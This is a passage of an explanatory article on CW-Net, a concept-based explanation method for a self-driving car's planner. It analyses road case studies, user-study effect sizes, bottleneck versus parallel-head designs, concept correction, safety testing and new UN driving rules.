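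This is another possible explanation for the car that stopped beside the traffic cone, and a parallel head could test it. An engineer could train a second classifier on the same frozen embeddings, using only the concept loss so that training wouldn't encourage it to copy the planner's choices, and run both classifiers on the logged scenes from the cone test. If the parallel head also predicted a stopped vehicle, the resemblance was already in the original planner's embedding. If only the in-path classifier predicted one, and the parallel head was about as accurate on other scenes, the planner loss probably caused the false prediction.

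## What did the tests with drivers and users show?

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net with people as well as on data. On the road, a safety driver formed a belief about why the car had stopped, saw the concept readings, and then either checked the belief or drove differently. In an online study, 120 people judged the same events with or without an explanation.

The road events are case studies that show how a reading can help someone, but not how often it does. MIT News and Tomov both describe a safety driver on a private track, and neither mentions drivers who met the same stops without the display. Each event included a check, but some checks prove much more than others.

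### The car beside the parked vehicles

When the car kept stopping before the pickup and drop-off zone, the driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a raised value for CLOSE ("close to another vehicle"). According to a Czech press report, Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, the driver then repositioned the car relative to the parked cars, the value fell, and the car drove on.

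This let the driver correctly predict that the car would continue if it had more room. It is weaker evidence that the planner had stopped because of CLOSE. Moving a car also changes its angle to the road, its distance from everything else nearby, and the trajectories the generator can propose, and it may change the car's speed. In simulation, this planner was somewhat weak at starting from a standstill, so if the car was already rolling when the driver switched self-driving back on, it might have continued regardless of its position.

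Suppose we begin with a 30% chance that the zone was the cause, 40% that it was closeness, and 30% that the planner had trouble starting from a standstill. Suppose also that the zone was still ahead after the move. The car would then have a 10% chance of driving on if the zone was the cause, and a 90% chance under either of the other explanations. If the car does drive on, the chance that the zone was the cause falls from 30% to about 5%, while closeness rises from 40% to 55% and the standstill explanation from 30% to 41%. The check nearly rules out the driver's first belief, the zone, but does little to distinguish between the other two explanations.

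The fall in the CLOSE reading doesn't help to separate them. Kenny and colleagues say in a footnote to their November 2024 text that this event used the parallel head, and an accurate head would show less CLOSE after the car moved away from other vehicles, whatever the planner was using to choose its path. Centrum.cz concludes that the explanation led the driver to a feature the model used, but this check can't establish that the model used it.

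The researchers could have left the car where it was and moved the parked vehicles instead. If the car then drove on, and stopped again when the vehicles were put back, its position and speed could not explain the change. This would show only that the parked vehicles affected the planner, perhaps through a different part of the embedding from the one the head used. To find out whether the planner used the same information as the head, an engineer would have to edit the embedding.

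### The cone

The driver blamed a traffic cone for the stops, but the screen showed ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") there. Removing the cone was a cleaner test than moving the car because it changed only one thing. The car stopped there again, which is strong evidence that the cone wasn't the cause. But the second stop doesn't favour ASV over other explanations, because a bump in the road, a map error or a shadow that confused the perception system would also have made the car stop again.

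Anyone could have removed the cone without a concept display, but the display gave the researchers a reason to doubt the driver's explanation and test it. That can be very useful, because people seldom test an explanation that seems obvious. Tomov adds that the display's explanation helped the researchers "ultimately resolve the car's quirk", but he doesn't describe the repair. If they retrained the planner on more empty roads that resembled scenes with stopped vehicles, and the car then no longer braked at this spot but drove as before elsewhere, the repair would be better evidence for ASV than the removal of the cone.

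### The cyclist

In the cyclist test, the driver first assumed that the planner was stopping for the cyclist, then became more cautious because the reading for BIKE ("close to cyclist") stayed below 1%. Later analysis of the planner's trajectories showed that a rule-based backup system, not the planner, had prevented a collision.

This is the strongest of the three checks. It compared what the planner proposed with what the car did, so it didn't depend on the classifier. It also confirmed the driver's practical conclusion that one shouldn't rely on this planner near cyclists.

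But the driver had drawn that conclusion from ambiguous evidence. CW-Net's classifier was very poor at recognising cyclists in held-out data, so it could have given a low reading even if the planner handled cyclists well. The driver was still right to slow down, because doing so added only a few seconds, while trusting a planner that handled cyclists badly could have killed the cyclist.

By the same reasoning, a high reading is more dangerous than a low one. Suppose BIKE had been at 90% because a parallel head had detected the cyclist in a part of the embedding that the reward layer did not use. The backup would still have stopped the car, and the driver would have had two reasons to trust the planner instead of one. We can tolerate more errors from a display that makes people more cautious than from one that reassures them.

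The BIKE reading also left out the most useful fact, that the backup system had applied the brakes. A warning light wired to that system would have shown the driver this at the first stop, without a classifier or percentages. An engineer would still want something like the concept reading to find out why the planner's path was unsafe.

### The event that was left out

The fourth event, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their results, is the one in which the display would have misled a driver. ASV was active, but a failure of the trajectory generator had caused the braking. The screen shows the reading for the chosen trajectory, which doesn't show that the planner had no better option.

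In two of the four events, braking began outside the reward layer. In one, the backup system stopped the car for the cyclist, and the reading was low, so the driver correctly began to doubt the planner. In the other, the omitted event, the reading was high, which gave a false reason for the braking. A classifier that reads the planner's embeddings, whether in-path or parallel, can't show a cause elsewhere in the car.

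Leaving the event out makes the road test results look better than they were, but the small number of events is a bigger problem. Even if the stops had been chosen at random, three helpful readings out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and three out of four with a rate as low as 19% (the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals). The stops weren't a random sample, because the researchers were looking for surprising behaviour. To find the real rate, a company would have to log every unexpected stop over several months, record each reading before anyone investigated, and count how often the investigation confirmed it.

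### What 120 people believed

For the online study in their November 2024 text, Kenny and colleagues used a between-subjects design in which one group received CW-Net's explanations for the road events and the control group received a generic sentence instead. Participants then rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed with the driver's original, wrong belief.

Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is 2.09 points, or 1.58 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d:

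d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

By convention, researchers call a d of 0.8 large. The effect was at least that large for each event:

| Event | d | Approximate 95% interval | Explained participant agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicles (CLOSE) | 0.83 | 0.46 to 1.20 | 72% |
| Cone (ASV) | 1.04 | 0.66 to 1.42 | 77% |
| Cyclist (BIKE) | 1.39 | 0.99 to 1.79 | 84% |
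| All events | 1.58 | 1.17 to 1.99 | 87% |

The intervals and the last column are calculated from d, assuming that each group had 60 people and that the ratings followed a bell curve. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanation would agree less with the wrong belief than a randomly chosen person who didn't see it. If the explanation had no effect, this chance would be 50%.

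The overall effect is larger than the effect for any single event. If each participant rated all three events, this is because a participant's average over three ratings varies less from person to person than a single rating does, so the same difference in points amounts to more standard deviations.

The effect was smallest for CLOSE, the event that used the parallel head, but this doesn't show that the head was the reason. Participants couldn't see how the classifier was connected to the planner. The stories also differed in other ways, such as how believable the driver's first explanation was, and the intervals for CLOSE and BIKE overlap. If anything, the CLOSE result is a warning, because an explanation from a head with no influence on the planner still changed people's minds, with an effect that researchers would normally call large.

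The average of 3.37 is also only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4. The explanations seem to have left people more doubtful about the driver's belief than sure it was wrong, which may be the right response to a reading of this quality.

### What the control group leaves open

The generic sentence gave the control group no alternative to the driver's belief that the car stopped for the cone, so they had little reason to disagree with it. Almost any specific rival explanation, even a false one, might have lowered their agreement. The study therefore shows that concept explanations can displace a wrong belief, but it doesn't compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

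A third group could have provided that comparison by seeing readings in the same format but from the wrong event, such as "close to cyclist" for the stop beside the cone. If their agreement with the driver fell as far as it did among people who saw the real readings, the effect would be due to having any alternative at all. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups requires about 64 people in each, or about 190 people for three groups.

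It would also help to measure how well participants predict the car's behavior, rather than whether they agree with a belief that the researchers already knew to be wrong. Participants could watch the car approach the same spot with the cone gone, or with a parked van added, and predict whether the car would stop. A faithful explanation should improve those predictions more than an invented one. An explanation that only sounds good might make participants more confident without making them more accurate.

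### The studies in the *Nature* version

The online studies in the *Nature* version come closer to this, because they asked people to predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown AI describes two. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and had 99 participants after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks. It tested situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next.

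MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do, in studies that used real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. Centrum.cz reports that experts and nonexperts saw different amounts of information about the concepts, and that the benefit was greatest when the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. None of these accounts gives effect sizes, so we can't compare them with those from the earlier study.

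Speed and steering are a better control than a generic sentence. Both groups in the 99-person study saw extra information, so an advantage for the concepts can't be due just to having more on the screen. But viewers can already see roughly how fast a car is going and which way it is turning, whereas concepts can draw attention to something in the scene that they had missed. "Approaching stopped vehicle" would help someone predict braking even if it came from a classifier that used only the view of the road and had no connection to the planner.

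This is a practical concern because of how the recordings were made. Tomov writes that the team gathered data with CW-Net on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown AI reports that a person was driving during the public-road recordings for the 99-person study, though the planner could still have computed trajectories and concept values in the background. If participants had to predict those trajectories, the concepts could have helped by showing how the planner worked. But if they had to predict what the car did, they were predicting a human driver's behavior, and the planner's concepts could have helped only by describing the road.

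A company could separate the two kinds of help by adding a group that sees concepts from a classifier trained on the scene description alone. In ordinary traffic, that group might do as well as the group that sees CW-Net's readings of the planner. CW-Net's readings should help more mainly where the planner gets the scene wrong, as it may have done at the cone. There, the scene-only classifier would correctly detect no stopped vehicle, and people would wrongly expect the car to drive on.

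The first study is small for drawing separate conclusions about its groups. With nine experts, one person's improvement of 45 percentage points would raise the group's average by 5 points. Motional engineers also know how such planners tend to fail, so they may interpret a puzzling reading better than a safety driver from another company.

The researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner, according to The Rundown AI. Nobody has shown that it reduces crashes. Centrum.cz notes that several of the researchers have ties to Motional and that they disclose a patent application for the technology. These interests make a replication by another group, on another company's planner, more valuable, though they don't cast doubt on the figures.

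### Would people notice a wrong explanation?

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, ran a simulated driving study with 232 participants in which the self-driving car's explanations sometimes contained errors. They measured how comfortable people felt relying on the car, how much they wanted to take control, how confident they were in the car's ability, and how satisfied they were with the explanations. They also took account of the driving situation and people's prior trust and expertise.

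The errors made all of these outcomes worse. *What did my car say?* reports that people even rated the car's driving lower after a wrong explanation, although the driving was identical. Severe errors and a greater potential for harm made the effect stronger. So at least some people noticed the errors, and they judged both the car and its explanations more harshly because of them.

Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), suggests why people might be good at this. Anyone with basic driving knowledge can judge an explanation of a car's behaviour, but spotting a mistake in a medical diagnosis or a bird identification takes an expert. A passenger who hears that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, for example, can look for the pedestrian.

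But people looking at the road can tell only whether an explanation is accurate. They can't tell whether it is faithful, which matters more with a parallel head.

People's reactions to visible errors can even work against faithful explanations. A car might display "Approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road because the planner has made that mistake, or because a badly trained classifier head has misread a planner that is working correctly. The passenger sees the same message either way and may lose confidence in the car's driving, which is justified in the first case but not in the second.

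A company under commercial pressure might respond by hiding readings that conflict with what the perception system detects. Judging by Kaufman and colleagues' results, passengers would probably be more satisfied. But this would also hide the reading beside the cone, the only sign on the screen that the planner might be misjudging an empty road.

Researchers could test whether people can recognise unfaithful explanations by varying accuracy and faithfulness separately. They would build a simple simulated planner whose decision process they know, then show each participant several drives with explanations that are right or wrong about the road, and right or wrong about why the planner acted. Participants would rate how far they trusted each explanation and predict what the car would do in a new scene. Over enough drives, some people might notice that accurate but unfaithful explanations never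 helped them predict the car's behaviour. They would have no way to notice this from a single drive, which is often all a robotaxi passenger has to judge from.

### What the display demands of the driver

The online participants could give the explanations their full attention. A safety driver has to watch the road while taking time to interpret the probabilities. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres during a two-second look at a screen. The online results therefore measure the benefit of the readings but leave out most of the distraction they would cause on the road.

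Drivers also have to compare the percentages with what is on the road. In the cyclist test, the driver had to notice that BIKE was low while a cyclist was on the road. Noticing that something is missing from the screen is harder than noticing a message that appears. The driver managed it over time, while the car kept stopping for the cyclist, but on a public road a driver may need to notice it the first time. The Rundown AI therefore says an important next step is to show that the insight arrives early enough for people to intervene reliably.

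Researchers could test this safely in a driving simulator. Participants would supervise a planner with a known blind spot, some with the concept display and some without. The researchers would record how soon each person took over and how long they looked away from the road. If the display led people to take over half a second earlier near cyclists but react a full second later to a hazard while reading it, its value would depend on which situation came up more often.

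Software could do some of the comparing for the driver. In the cyclist test, a program could have sounded a single warning when the perception system reported a cyclist but BIKE stayed near zero. At the cone, it could have checked for the opposite mismatch, with ASV high and no stopped vehicle detected. The driver would then have to look at the display only when the classifier and the perception system didn't match. But with a classifier as inaccurate as the one in the November 2024 text, mismatches would be so frequent that most drivers would soon switch the warning off.

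## Which design suits which purpose?

A display that distracts a driver may still help an engineer, who can study the same readings at her desk. Her choice of design depends on faithfulness and on practical matters, such as whether someone has to repeat the planner's safety tests.

| | Parallel head | Post-hoc bottleneck | Bottleneck from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the planner's decisions stay the same? | Yes | Mostly (94 to 95% agreement for CW-Net) | There is no earlier planner to match |
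| Does the planner need new safety tests? | No, but the display needs its own | Yes | Yes, like any new planner |
| Can a person change the decision by correcting a concept? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What labels does it need? | Concept labels for some recorded scenes | Concept labels, plus the original planner's choices | Concept labels for the scenes that train the whole planner |
| What access does it need? | The planner's embeddings | The embeddings and control of the last layer | The whole training process |
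| What must engineers do after retraining the planner? | Retrain and recheck the head | Retrain both new layers, then repeat the safety tests | Recheck the concepts, which retrain with the planner, and repeat the safety tests |

The parallel head looks best for a company that already has a planner. A company that hasn't built one yet should consider the design in the last column, because concepts are easier to read from a network that learned them. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their standard networks, the probes got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks. On the x-rays, the probes' error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottlenecks.

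Training with concepts had other benefits. With a quarter of the x-ray data, a sequential bottleneck graded knees about as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the species wrong, and the bottlenecks got 48 to 50% wrong. Several species share each concept, so the bottlenecks had seen "black wing" against many backgrounds and relied on the background less. Koh and colleagues caution that this benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes, so a driving planner trained with concepts might not cope better with an unfamiliar road.

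### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues call it test-time intervention when a person edits a predicted concept and the network recomputes its output. Suppose a network rates two features of a knee x-ray from 0 to 3 and calculates the arthritis grade as

grade = 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.7 × joint narrowing.

A concept bottleneck model predicts 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing, and from these values it computes a grade of 1.9. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.7.

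Suppose an ordinary network computes the grade, R(z) = 1.9, and a parallel head displays C(z) = 2 for bone spurs. If the radiologist overwrites the 2, the grade stays at 1.9, because R's only input is the embedding z, which hasn't changed.

Koh and colleagues tested how much corrections help by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck did best once all ten were correct, because its final part was trained on true labels. But a joint bottleneck with too little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after and the later layers processed the corrections wrongly.

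Corrections are also awkward when the final layer receives logits, as it does in CW-Net, because a label of "yes" has no natural logit. In the bird network, Koh and colleagues replaced the logit with a very high or very low value from the training data. Corrections worked better in a version that passed on probabilities, but without corrections its error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

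Larger gains need closer scrutiny. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that classifies images from captions. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the system most often got wrong. However, the researchers took that concept from the correct class, which required knowing the answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a useful control that edits the same number of concepts per image but scrambles the pairing of concept names and values. The comparison indicates that the gain in that study depended on pairing them correctly.

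A planner has a concept value for each of its 146 candidate paths, but a driver would give only one answer for the whole scene. If she says there is no stopped vehicle, the software could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to the same low value for every path. With a linear reward layer, the concept would then no longer affect the ranking, which is what she wanted. But if she says there is a cyclist and the software sets "close to cyclist" to the same high value for every path, every reward changes by the same amount and the car follows the same path as before. Her answer can therefore cancel a false concept but can't supply a missing one. To account for the cyclist, the software would have to work out how close each path comes to the cyclist, and the reward layer would have to have learned to give the close ones lower rewards.

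A driver can brake or steer faster than she can correct a concept's percentage. Such corrections are more useful to an engineer replaying a recorded scene, or to a doctor who recognises a bone spur but isn't sure how it should affect the grade.

### Corrections without a bottleneck

A person can also correct concepts in a network that has no bottleneck, using the steering recipe that Laguna and colleagues developed. An engineer can use it to test a planner, but their aim was better decisions, and they measure success by what they call intervenability:

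intervenability = average of [L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

L is the loss, y the correct answer, and ŷ and ŷ′ the network's outputs before and after the correction. If a correction raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 70%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36, a gain of 0.33. A score near zero can mean either that the network's output doesn't depend on the concepts or that its concept predictions were already correct.

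On artificial data where the concepts fully determined the answer, corrections helped the unmodified network, though much less than they helped a bottleneck. But when the researchers labelled only 30 of the 120 concepts that mattered, the unmodified network outperformed the bottleneck trained from the start, and corrections made a post-hoc bottleneck worse. Any list of driving concepts is bound to be incomplete, so a planner's situation is probably closer to the second case.

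The chest x-ray networks responded to corrections only after Laguna and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) their later layers, but corrections then helped them more than they helped bottlenecks. Even without corrections, fine-tuning raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for a bottleneck trained from the start. On the artificial data, corrections still had a clear effect when the probe and the fine-tuning used only 50 examples, 0.5% of the original validation set. By contrast, CW-Net's in-path version needs the planner's original training data and concept labels.

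If a company used the recipe without fine-tuning, its planner would drive exactly as before until someone made a correction. But each correction would make the reward layer rank embeddings that no real scene had produced, so the company would have to test the corrections before allowing them in a moving car. Fine-tuning changes the reward layer and so produces a new planner.

All these corrections apply to one case at a time. In *Intervening in Black Box* (ICCV computer-vision conference, 2025), Xiong, Dong and colleagues try to make them permanent. Their system, CBM-HNMU, finds classes that an image network often confuses and trains a bottleneck to imitate the network on them. It then automatically finds the concepts that push the bottleneck towards wrong answers and sets their weights to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to copy the corrected bottleneck on the confused classes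 and the network's own earlier outputs on the rest.

The largest improvement was on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 80.92% to 83.56%, and most were about one point or less. Across Xiong and colleagues' six comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 0.72 points when their method chose which concepts to remove, and by 0.30 when the concepts were chosen at random. Around 40% of the gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on which concepts the program removed, and may come from the extra training. The method could suit an engineer who wants to repair a planner, but it changes the planner's weights, so she would have to repeat the safety tests and retrain any parallel head.

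### New safety tests

For safety testing, a post-hoc bottleneck is a new planner, even though its encoders are frozen. Suppose the original planner has driven 10 million kilometres without a serious failure. With no failures in n kilometres, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per kilometre, or 0.3 per million kilometres here. This evidence still applies after adding a parallel head, but not after replacing the reward layer, because the new planner might fail in the 5 or 6% of scenes where it chooses differently. Getting the same assurance from driving alone would take another 10 million kilometres without a serious failure.

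Engineers can reduce that work by running both planners on recorded scenes and examining the choices that differ. They would still need simulation and road tests, because a car that chooses differently soon reaches situations that aren't in the recordings.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's full life, show that their tests are credible, and monitor and report how the cars perform on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the two legal texts, adds that they must document a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these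 duties than on fixed tests with pass marks.

These accounts include no specific procedure for replacing a planner's last layer or adding a monitor, but the general duties would probably apply differently to the two changes. A safety case for a planner with a new reward layer needs new evidence about how the planner drives. For a parallel head, the manufacturer would mainly have to show that the head can't delay or disturb the planner. If another system acts on the head's readings, for example by slowing the car when "close to cyclist" is high, the head becomes part of the driving system and needs the same scrutiny.

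The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules don't cover assisted systems and that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. That date is consistent with a United Nations notice (2026), which records that the Secretary-General received one of the texts on 28 July 2026 and that it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months. Tomov suggests that technology like CW-Net could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency, but none of these accounts mentions a duty to explain decisions through concepts. Since the rules are for cars that need no driver, they also offer little guidance on displays for people who supervise an assisted car.

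### When the planner changes

A parallel head can stop working when the planner is replaced, even if the new planner drives exactly like the old one. Suppose the old planner's embedding is (speed, stopped vehicle), its reward layer has the weights (1, −2), and the head detects stopped vehicles from the second number. Engineers retrain the planner from a new random starting point, and the embedding becomes (stopped vehicle, speed) with the weights (−2, 1). Every reward is identical, but the second number is now speed, so the head reports a stopped vehicle whenever the car is going fast.

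Engineers often continue training an existing planner instead of starting again, which may change the embeddings less. There seem to be no published figures on how quickly a concept head degrades between releases of a driving planner. Laguna and colleagues could keep their probe after fine-tuning only because they didn't change the layers that produce the embeddings. If they had changed those layers, they would ideally have retrained the probe too.

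The failure is also hard to notice, because an outdated head continues to display believable percentages while the car drives well. By contrast, if a company forgot to update a post-hoc bottleneck after retraining the encoders, the car would probably drive badly and testers would find out. The simplest protection is to store an identifier for the exact planner weights with each head, and have the software run the head only if the planner's weights match.

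The company doesn't have to relabel everything for each release. A label such as "close to cyclist" describes the recorded scene, so it remains valid when the planner changes. Engineers can run the old scenes through the new planner and retrain the head. They need new labels for new cities or types of road, and for new trajectories if the labels describe individual candidates. They also have to recheck accuracy and calibration, and retest whether the planner uses each concept, because a concept that affected the old planner's choices may not affect the new one's.

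When an engineer replaces the planner and trains a new head, either can change a reading. Suppose the reading for "close to cyclist" rises from 1% to 60% on the same recorded scene. The engineer can train the head five times on each planner from different random starting points. If the readings for each planner vary by only 5 points, the head's training is unlikely to explain the change. The new planner probably represents something about the scene differently, and she can investigate whether it is the cyclist.

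Adding a concept is easier with a parallel head, which needs only one more output. In a bottleneck, the new concept adds an input to the reward layer and can change the driving. Removing concepts or faulty labels from a bottleneck normally requires retraining it. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) examines ways to update the bottleneck instead, and compares them with full retraining on accuracy and running time. These methods could save a company work when it finds bad labels, but fitting concepts to a planner whose embeddings have changed is a different problem.

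### The engineer

A parallel head is usually better for debugging a planner. The engineer wants to understand the planner that is on the road, and a bottleneck would give her the concepts of another model that imitates it. With a parallel head, she can also add a concept and have readings for thousands of recorded stops the same day, without affecting any car. Some readings will be wrong, but she can check them.

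Suppose an engineer has 200 unexplained stops, and the concept classifier outputs "approaching stopped vehicle" in 120 of them. She edits the embeddings to lower the classifier's score for that concept, and in 45 cases the planner no longer stops. If random edits of the same size rarely have this effect, she should start with those 45 and look at what the places have in common, since the classifier may be detecting junctions rather than stopped vehicles. In the other 75, something else was enough to stop the car, so adding training scenes with stopped vehicles might not help.

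An engineer designing a new planner could also train a version with a bottleneck. If it drives as well as the version without one, she gains concepts that are easier to correct and a ranking she can recompute from a short list of numbers. If it drives worse, that suggests her list of concepts leaves out something the planner needs.

### The safety driver

A safety driver has a few seconds to decide whether to take over, so she needs readings that predict what the car is about to do. In principle, a bottleneck suits her better than parallel classifiers if the bottleneck planner is driving the car, because its readings determine how it ranks the candidates.

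This advantage matters little if the readings are as inaccurate as CW-Net's were in November 2024, because drivers have to interpret them at a glance. Before giving drivers the display, a company should check the accuracy of the readings on the roads where the display will be used, and test in a simulator whether it helps drivers take over in time.

A parallel head could serve a driver if the car ran the editing test on each reading and displayed only the concepts that passed. The company could then keep its tested planner. But the reward layer would have to run at least twice for every decision. And if two concepts were each enough to stop the car, the driver would see neither, because the car would still stop when either one alone was removed.

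### The investigator

After a crash, an investigator has to explain one decision by the planner that was driving, and other people will challenge her account. If the planner had a concept bottleneck, she can recompute its ranking from the recorded concept values, then check whether those values meant what their names suggest. If it was an ordinary planner, she shouldn't build a bottleneck version to explain the decision, because that would be a different planner from the one that made it.

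Even if the car didn't have a parallel head, she can still train one on the frozen planner months later, as long as the company kept the exact weights and enough data. An independent laboratory could choose the concepts and label the scenes, so the explanation wouldn't depend on a display that the manufacturer designed.

Whether she can rerun the planner depends largely on what the car's data recorder stores. The new UN rules require a recorder for safety-relevant data, but a record of the displayed percentages wouldn't be enough. If each candidate's embedding held 100 numbers of 4 bytes each, storing all 146 candidates would take about 58 kilobytes per decision. At ten decisions a second, the last 30 seconds before a crash would take 17.5 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. The recorder should also store the scene description and the candidate trajectories, so that she can rerun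 the encoders as well as the reward layer.

She would first establish which part of the car was in control, since the trajectory generator or the emergency brake may have determined what happened. She would then rerun the planner to confirm that it repeats the recorded choice. Then she can change the scene description, for example by deleting a vehicle, and see whether the planner chooses another path. This gives better evidence than editing an embedding, because she knows exactly what she removed.

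If the emergency brake had failed in Kenny and colleagues' cyclist test and the car had hit the cyclist, an investigator could have deleted the cyclist from the perception system's output and rerun the planner. If all 146 rewards had been unchanged, she could have stated that the planner chose without any information about the cyclist. She wouldn't have needed a concept classifier to show this, and a low reading for "close to cyclist" would have added little.

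The traffic cone would be a harder case because, if the scene description contained no stopped vehicle, she would have nothing to delete. She would have to train a parallel head and edit the embeddings instead. Even if lowering the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" made the planner drive on, she should report only that its choice depended on a pattern in the embedding that usually accompanies stopped vehicles, not that the planner had mistaken an empty road for one with a stopped vehicle.
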